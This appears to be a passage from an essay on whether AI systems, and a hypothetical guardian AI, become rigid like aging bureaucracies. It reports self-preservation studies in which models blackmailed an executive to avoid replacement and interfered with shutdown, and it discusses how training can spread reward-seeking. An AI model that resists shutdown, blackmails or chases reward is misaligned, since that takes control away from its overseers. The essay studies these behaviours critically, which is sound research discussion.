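Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The first term, a covariance, is positive if answers that show the trait become more common relative to the rest. The second term measures changes in the answers' own trait scores. It is zero for traits that a reader can judge from the answer alone. For example, a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

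Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers show a certain trait. In one training step, those answers become 4 per cent more likely and the others 1 per cent less likely, because answers with the trait happen to be correct more often. The trait's share rises to 20.8 per cent. If the same relative advantage continued for 50 steps, the share would reach about 75 per cent, although the trait was never directly rewarded. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread this way.

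Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across versions of the experiment. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After each of 100 training steps, they estimated how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions should have changed, and their estimates closely matched separate measurements. The experiment shows how an unrewarded trait can spread, but the trait was deference to users, so the result is not evidence that self-preservation spreads.

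In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), it measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will earn a reward and doing that.

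Training on more kinds of task favours strategies that help with all of them over habits that help with only one. If developers spread 1,000 training steps evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 steps of reinforcement. With 100 kinds, it gets about ten. A strategy that helps with every kind can get all 1,000 steps in either case. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a toy model, where, with enough variety in the tasks, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

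Staying in operation is also useful in many kinds of task, so the same pressure might favour it. This is an inference, and it would hold only if training often let models gain by avoiding interruption. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and stresses that it is far from certain that any will arise. Some training techniques may help well-behaved motives compete with them.

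### The likeness to officials

Training resembles Downs's account of officials because the mix of types can change even if no individual does. In the invented bureau with an age lump, the climbers' share fell only because climbers left faster than conservers, which corresponds to the first term of the Price equation. If climbers had given up hope of promotion and become conservers, that change would belong in the second term.

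In Downs's account, conservers are officials who choose to stay in a bureau because it offers them the security they want. No similar choice determines which answers a model keeps giving. Developers decide what training rewards and can change it quickly, while a bureau's managers can't easily change which of their staff want security.

Timing is a more important difference. Selection among officials continues as long as the bureau exists, so it can make an old bureau more conservative than a young one. Most selection by training happens before a model enters service. If the company then leaves the weights unchanged, this selection stops, whatever traits the model has by then.

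Some selection may continue after deployment. *Alignment by Socialization* points out that customers give their next job to the copy of an agent that completed the last one, and that platforms cut off copies that break rules. If those copies had different memories or instructions, the surviving group could gradually diverge from the original one, much as the staff who stay at a bureau come to differ from the staff it started with. Whether the surviving copies became more self-protective would depend on what customers rewarded.

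### Tests of shutdown and replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models try to avoid being replaced. They gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant in a fictional business. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it, and also came across compromising information about him. The researchers had deliberately left it few harmless ways to prevent the replacement. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

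In that version the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, so the researchers tested the two causes separately. Some models still resorted to blackmail when there was no conflict and they were told that their successor would share their goal. An agent that cared only about its task should have had little reason to object to such a successor, unless it doubted what it was told. The result fits poorly with purely instrumental self-preservation. The models may have valued their own continuation, or they may have been continuing a story that seemed to lead to blackmail.

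Some evidence suggests that the models' behaviour depended on whether they believed the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use at the time.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran a simpler test. Models worked through easy mathematics problems and were told partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Even when instructed not to, some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish. The rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of those instructions.

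Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then repeated its test with clearer instructions. Most models resisted less, though a few, including Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, still interfered with the shutdown in some runs.

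Confusion about priorities therefore explains much of Palisade's result, but probably not all of it. Even the clearest cases look more like determination to finish a task than a wish to survive, as Omohundro's argument would predict. The result is worrying either way, because an operator who needs to stop a system may have no time to improve the wording of its instructions. All the models in both studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so their rates should not be applied to current models.

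No study appears to have measured whether an AI system's self-preservation rises with its time in service, which would be the closest parallel to Downs's claim. The models in these tests began each short run with no history in the job. To test the idea properly, researchers would keep one system in a job for months or years, with its memories and instructions, and repeatedly offer to replace it. They would make the same offer to a fresh copy with the same weights. If only the older system resisted, its accumulated records would be the likely cause.

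## Whether a guardian AI would age like a bureau

A guardian AI would have no pension to protect and no colleagues who joined in the same year, so much of what Downs wrote about cautious officials could not apply to it. Other causes of rigidity don't depend on careers, and some of them could still affect it, depending on its design.

### Downs's mechanisms without people

A guardian AI might be a single mind with one memory that makes every decision. Or it might consist of many cooperating copies, because it would have to watch thousands of laboratories, ports and computer networks at once.

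| Cause of rigidity | What it requires | Many copies | A single mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and ageing staff | Members who gain or lose personally from a change | Disappears | Disappears |
| Distortion between ranks | Levels that condense what they pass on | Returns in a weaker form | Disappears |
| Costly change | Time to teach, test and coordinate | Teaching is cheap, testing is not | Teaching is cheap, testing is not |
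| Outside clients | People who have arranged their affairs around a rule | Remains | Remains |
| Blame for visible failures | Disasters that are easier to see than needless precautions | Remains | Remains |

Copies of a program don't retire or lose rank in a reorganization. A guardian could still have an instrumental reason to resist replacement, but that reason need not grow stronger with years of service. Competition for promotion could return if the guardian gave its hardest decisions to the copies with the best records. Copies practised in common emergencies might then beat more flexible ones, as in Harrington's model.

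Distortion depends on how much one reader can take in. Suppose 10,000 copies of the AI write a total of five million words a day, in reports of 500 words each. A human director who reads for four hours at 250 words a minute gets through 60,000, so a human agency needs several levels of staff to condense the rest. A coordinating copy might read everything and need no levels, though with a hundred million copies it would probably need summaries too. Copies with the same goal would have no career reason to flatter the reader. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that AI systems in different parts of an institution might acquire slightly different values and come into conflict.

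One of their safeguards against such changes resembles the start of Downs's rigidity cycle. They suggest that AI researchers be supervised by copies that have spent much less time on the subject and that must approve every insight or new design. A guardian could make more supervisors whenever a queue formed, which no bureau director can do. But a supervisor that knows less than the researcher may reject good ideas because it can't tell them from dangerous ones.

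Teaching a guardian AI a new procedure would take far less effort than teaching a bureau. The invented bureau, in which 1,000 people each needed two eight-hour days of training, took 16 years to recover the time spent on it. If one copy of the guardian spent the same 16 hours learning the procedure and the guardian then copied the result to the other 999, it would recover the time in about six days. Testing the new version could take much longer, and would matter more, because any mistake would be in every copy.

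Outsiders' reliance on existing rules might make it harder for a guardian AI to change them than for a bureau. A government that trusted the guardian might disband part of its army, and an energy company might design reactors to its safety limits. The guardian would have to consider even clients who never lobbied for a rule, because breaking a promise to a disarmed country could start a war.

Overseers would blame a guardian if it relaxed a rule and a disaster followed, but they could rarely blame it for keeping a useless precaution, because nobody can show that a precaution prevented nothing. If they could switch the guardian off, it would therefore have a reason to keep every precaution. Taking that power away would not remove the bias, because the guardian could not tell from its own records which precautions were useless either. Developers might also introduce the bias by training the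 system mainly on its failures.

### Hanson on why large systems decay

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as a software engineer for nine years, thinks large systems become rigid because of how their parts fit together. In *Will World Government Rot?* he calls this process rot. Programmers begin with a system whose parts are fairly independent, then make haphazard changes to accommodate new hardware, new customers and requests for features. These changes make the parts depend more on one another, which makes each later change harder to make. Programmers can restructure the system to make it flexible again for a while, but they almost always eventually discard it and write a new one.

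Rules can become entangled in the same way. In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson discusses an organization's rules on pay and travel expenses with the philosopher Agnes Callard. If somebody amends both so that staff can't claim the same cost twice, anyone who later changes one has to check the other. No physical wear is involved, and programmers may find a program hard to adapt even if it has survived unchanged for a century.

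Callard asked why programmers don't just make changes that create no such links. Hanson said he had no good answer, but that the pattern is clear to people who write a lot of software. His theory therefore generalizes from engineers' experience and doesn't explain why the links are unavoidable.

His other examples vary in strength. Legal systems are the closest parallel, since they also consist of written instructions that have to agree. People have occasionally restructured them too. The emperor Justinian ordered a simpler Roman legal code, which Napoleon later adapted and spread across Europe. Firms grow more slowly as they get older, but their risk of dying does not rise with age, and they may also slow down because they have already reached most of their customers. Empires fall for many reasons, including invasion, so their collapse is weak evidence about tangled rules.

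Hanson fears that nothing would replace a decayed world authority. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* he points out that half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were not in it 20 years earlier. "We keep replacing them, so society stays healthy," he says. Government agencies have few rivals, so they can survive for a long time while their performance declines. People may not notice the decline until an emergency, such as an army's first war after decades of peace or a public health agency's first pandemic in a generation. A guardian against rare catastrophes would spend most of its time between emergencies, so its decline could also go unnoticed.

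He also thinks a world government that noticed its own decay might forbid further change. Callard was less troubled by this, because if everyone stopped changing, institutions would have less to adapt to and people might live contentedly. Forbidding change would help a guardian AI only if it could stop every change that matters to its job, including the evolution of natural viruses.

Callard described another cause of growing procedure, unrelated to ambition. In her university department, people wanted decisions to be fair and consistent, so they needed a committee to oversee those decisions, and then a fair way to choose the committee. She thought everyone disliked the result. A guardian would face at least as much demand for fairness, since its decisions would affect whole countries. Refusing to treat past decisions as precedents might not prevent the problem. Hanson noted that most of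 the world relies less on precedent than American courts do, but its law has become complicated anyway.

### Old software that stays flexible

Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, disputed the pattern itself in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*. Lemire's example was Linux, an operating system first written for one type of personal computer. Its core now runs much of the internet, and the core of Android is based on it. By 2015 Linux had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considered it thousands of times more flexible than the original.

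He attributed this mainly to modularity. If a phone makes no sound, the fault probably lies in the few thousand lines that control the sound chip, and a programmer can ignore the other millions. Automatic tests also show when a change in one part has broken another. He believed that heavily revised software becomes rigid more slowly than software that people seldom touch, whereas the opposite should be true if updates caused ageing. He expected older AI systems to be better at most things than younger ones.

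Hanson answered nearly a year later in *Why Does Software Rot?*. He divided a system into content, which people can change without changing the rest, and architecture, which they can't. He thought Linux and similar systems had grown old and large because their architecture suited a stable problem and nobody had needed to change it. When a new environment requires a different architecture, programmers mostly have to start again.

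The reply makes the theory harder to test. If architecture is whatever proved too hard to change, no long-lived system can count against Hanson. A fair test would be to identify a system's architecture in advance and then see whether programmers manage to change it. The evidence on both sides comes from software that people maintained, and Lemire noted that no programmer could remember all of Linux, but a guardian AI might remember all of its own rules and the connections between them.

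A guardian's architecture could include its definition of a catastrophe and the list of people who may give it orders. Its precautions, such as a limit on machines that make DNA, would be part of its content. It might revise these precautions for centuries without difficulty, and then fail when people began to copy their minds into computers and its definition of a human being no longer covered everyone it was supposed to protect.

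Hanson left open whether a world authority could avoid decay by staying simple and modular. He did name one kind of software that lasts, programs for calculating with matrices (tables of numbers). These still work after decades because mathematicians don't change the definitions. Few of the threats a guardian would face are as stable as those definitions.

### The case for lasting stability

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, but they don't say how likely this is. They assume that AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that somebody with enough resources wants stability.

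Writing preserves a founder's words but little of their judgment. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a technology they never saw. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a computer emulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. It could then start up that mind and ask it about new problems as they arose.

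Digital error correction would keep that mind intact. In the simplest scheme, a computer stores several copies of each bit (a 0 or 1) and uses the majority value. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven less than once in two billion. These figures assume the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would also need copies on several continents.

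However, a working AI has to learn, and learning changes it even if every calculation is correct. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction does not protect against this. If an AI's values are spread through its habits of thought, as people's seem to be, new experience might change those values.

They therefore rely on the design of the institution, which would give less power to systems that had been learning for a long time and often reset systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it would start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions. If the order changed the answer, or if a less informed copy strongly objected to what a more informed one wanted, the institution would suspect value drift. A majority vote would remove random errors, but not a mistake that all the copies tend to make.

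Some arguments might unsettle every copy that heard them. A very cautious institution could build simple systems to recognize such arguments and keep them away from the rest of the institution, or it could halt philosophy or technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability on Earth for millions of years because it would be compatible with "complete stagnation". They hope few institutions would go that far, but think it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

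### A preserved goal and an outdated rule

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, reached a similar view with less confidence. He thought advanced technology could weaken most of the forces that have ended past regimes, such as the deaths of leaders. He found it harder to dismiss competition between societies, which Hanson had emphasized when he criticized Karnofsky's earlier essays.

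Karnofsky replied that competition might end too. Whoever first developed AI that automates science could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He did not claim to know whether any of this would happen.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson added that living forever doesn't give anyone stable values, because nations and cities have no natural lifespan and their values still often change. He also doubted that an AI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not affect. Finnveden and colleagues do disagree with him here, since they think an institution could probably contain the drift even if individual systems' values shifted.

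Karnofsky and Finnveden and colleagues are partly addressing a different question from Hanson's. They ask whether an authority could keep its power and its goals, while Hanson asks whether it could still adapt. They also point to different effects of having no rivals, which could let a government keep its chosen arrangements but also prevent anyone from replacing it if it decayed. A single guardian could keep its power and goals and still lose its ability to adapt.

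According to Wikisum, Downs distinguished a bureau's broad policy goals, the long-term objectives behind its main social functions, from its specific goals, the particular actions by which it tries to achieve them. A guardian AI should keep the broad goal of protecting humanity, but it has to be able to change its specific goals.

Suppose in its tenth year a guardian bans all work on a dangerous virus because no vaccine exists. Fifty years later, a natural relative of the virus starts to spread, and researchers could make a vaccine quickly if they could grow the banned virus. Error correction has preserved the ban exactly, and the guardian's broad goal hasn't drifted, but the ban now stops people from preventing a catastrophe.

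A stored mind that understood the purpose of the ban would probably allow the research if asked. But Finnveden and colleagues would have the institution consult it when a situation is uncertain or the stakes are high. An outdated rule often leaves no uncertainty about what to do, and the stakes may not look high until the virus has spread. The rest of the guardian could therefore enforce the ban without consulting the stored mind, even though that mind was intact and correct.

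### Rederiving rules from their reasons

The guardian could avoid this if it recorded why it had adopted each rule. For the virus ban, it would record that the ban depended on the lack of a vaccine, and it could regularly check whether that was still true. Recorded reasons kept the lists of instructions short in Chakrabarti's experiment. The guardian should also keep the original evidence, because repeated summaries can drop important conditions, as they did in the memory experiments.

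A rule is harder to repeal once others have relied on it as a promise. For example, ten countries might close their military laboratories because the guardian has banned work on a virus everywhere. A vaccine could later remove the original reason for the ban, but those countries would be less safe if others could resume the work. Their reliance is a new reason to keep the ban, and it wouldn't appear in the record of why the ban was made. The guardian would have to keep track of everyone who had come to depend on each rule, including people who never told it.

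Irreversible harm also makes it reasonable to keep rules that are probably useless. Say that a rule costs one unit a year and the guardian is 99 per cent sure that it is obsolete. If the rule is still needed, dropping it brings a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost a million units. The expected loss from dropping it is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 units a year

The guardian should keep the rule unless it is more than 99.99 per cent sure that nobody needs it. If it has 10,000 rules like this, about 9,900 do nothing, but it is right to keep them all. This is another form of Downs's rational inertia.

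More certainty would help, but a successful precaution tends to prevent the events that would show whether it is needed. Suppose the guardian thinks there is an even chance that a threat is real, and that a real threat would carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year without a rule to prevent it. If the rule prevents every disaster, a century without one is equally likely whether or not the threat is real, so the odds stay even. The guardian could suspend the rule to find out, but even after 50 years with neither the rule nor a disaster, there would still be a 27 per cent chance that the threat was real.

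The guardian may be able to get other evidence by studying intercepted plots, running simulations, or relaxing the rule in one small region first. These methods work better for some dangers than for others. The guardian can safely test a looser limit on reactor temperatures in one region, but a virus that escapes during a regional trial will spread to other regions.

### A century of precedents

Suppose that a guardian makes one decision a day that binds it in later cases. It would have about 36,500 precedents after a century, although the number would be lower if old precedents covered more and more new cases, as in Schulz's university. Any two of them might conflict, so the number of pairs to check is

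36,500 × 36,499 / 2 ≈ 666 million

A computer that compared 1,000 pairs a second would finish in just under eight days. Some conflicts appear only when three precedents apply at once, and there are about 8.1 trillion sets of three. The same computer would need about 257 years to check those sets, but a thousand such computers would need about three months, so the checking would not be a serious obstacle for a machine.

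Conflicts between precedents would become more frequent as the guardian aged. If one pair in a million conflicts, the first year's precedents form about 66,000 pairs and probably contain no conflict. The hundredth year's precedents form over 13 million new pairs, with one another and with older precedents, and add roughly 13 conflicts. Each new decision is more likely to contradict an old one, even though the guardian decides the same number of cases each year and is no more timid.

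When precedents conflict, somebody has to decide which one yields. Suppose the guardian once promised a country, in return for access to its laboratories, never to read its government's private messages, and separately promised that country's neighbours to investigate every credible sign of an engineered disease. It now has good reason to think that the government's messages contain such a sign.

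More computing power would help the guardian predict the consequences of breaking either promise. It wouldn't help it decide how much a broken promise matters compared with a small reduction in risk, or whether the neighbours' claim is stronger than the government's. The goal of protecting humanity from catastrophe doesn't settle these questions, since both promises served it. A fixed rule, such as always following the newer precedent, would resolve every conflict instantly, but every government would learn that the guardian keeps a promise only until it makes a new one that conflicts with it.

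### Remedies and their dangers

Anything that helps a guardian drop obsolete rules may also help it drop necessary ones. People may want some of its constraints to be hard to change, because they couldn't depend on a guardian that gave up a constraint whenever a criminal or a hostile government invented a clever argument against it.

Precedents could expire. If each lasted 20 years, a guardian that adopted one a day would have at most 7,300 in force, not counting renewals, and one would come up for renewal each day. Unlike a busy legislature, a guardian would have time to examine each one carefully. But an enemy would know when each protection might lapse, and a country that had given up its weapons in return for a 20-year promise might start to rebuild them in the nineteenth year. The guardian could exempt promises from expiry, but these would then accumulate, and they are among the hardest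 rules to reconcile.

Periodic rederivation would go further. Each time, a fresh copy of the guardian would receive the original goal and current facts, but not the existing rules, and write its own. The guardian would then compare the two sets of rules. This could reveal a rule that survived only because later rules referred to it. But the fresh copy would know only what its briefing contained, so whoever wrote the briefing would greatly influence the result. If the briefing left out a rare danger, the copy might see no need for the rule against it.

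Frequent reviews would also give the guardian more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. If each review has a 0.1 per cent chance of removing an essential safeguard, yearly reviews have a 9.5 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a century and a 63 per cent chance in a thousand years. A review every ten years would reduce the risk over a century to 1 per cent, but an obsolete rule could then last up to a decade longer.

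A successor system could replace the whole guardian, including its architecture, much as programmers discard old software and the leaders Downs describes set up a new organization outside the old hierarchy. But the transfer could change the guardian's goal or leave a gap in protection, and the old guardian might choose a successor that shares its blind spots. Finnveden and colleagues propose that trusted systems test any replacement. This would make a disloyal successor less likely, but it could also rule out one that was right to disagree.

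Candidates could instead compete in simulated emergencies, with the best taking over for a fixed term. Hanson told Callard that he would rather set up the right sort of competition and leave people to work out how to win it, as organizers do in sport. Such contests would restore some of the pressure a sole guardian lacks. But they would reward skill at the emergencies the organizers had thought of, and a candidate might learn to win the contests without being good at the job. Real competition between armed guardians would test them better, but it could cause the kind of war they were supposed to prevent.

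A guardian AI with a narrow remit would have less that could decay. Hanson advises making rules about very few things. A guardian might, for example, deal only with engineered diseases and nuclear weapons and leave everything else to governments. It would have fewer precedents, and fewer people would depend on them. But it would have no authority to act on a new kind of threat, and if it could extend its own remit, it might gradually take on more work, as Downs expected of old bureaus.

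Politicians can end a bureau, and outside reviewers with the power to suspend a rule or replace the guardian would provide a similar check on a guardian AI. They could also settle conflicts between promises on behalf of the people affected, which computing power can't do. Finnveden and colleagues' idea of a stable institution that remains open to democratic votes would allow such reviewers. The reviewers would need to be able to overrule the guardian, so anyone who bribed or threatened them could use the same power to remove a safeguard.

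Requiring wide agreement would make that abuse harder, but it would also make obsolete rules harder to repeal. Suppose nine reviewers judge independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognizing that a rule is obsolete. They will almost always repeal it if a simple majority is enough, but only 39 per cent of the time if all nine have to agree. The guardian's designers could require unanimity for a few limits on its own power and a simple majority for everything else. They would then have to decide which rules belong in each group without knowing which will be out of date in a hundred years.
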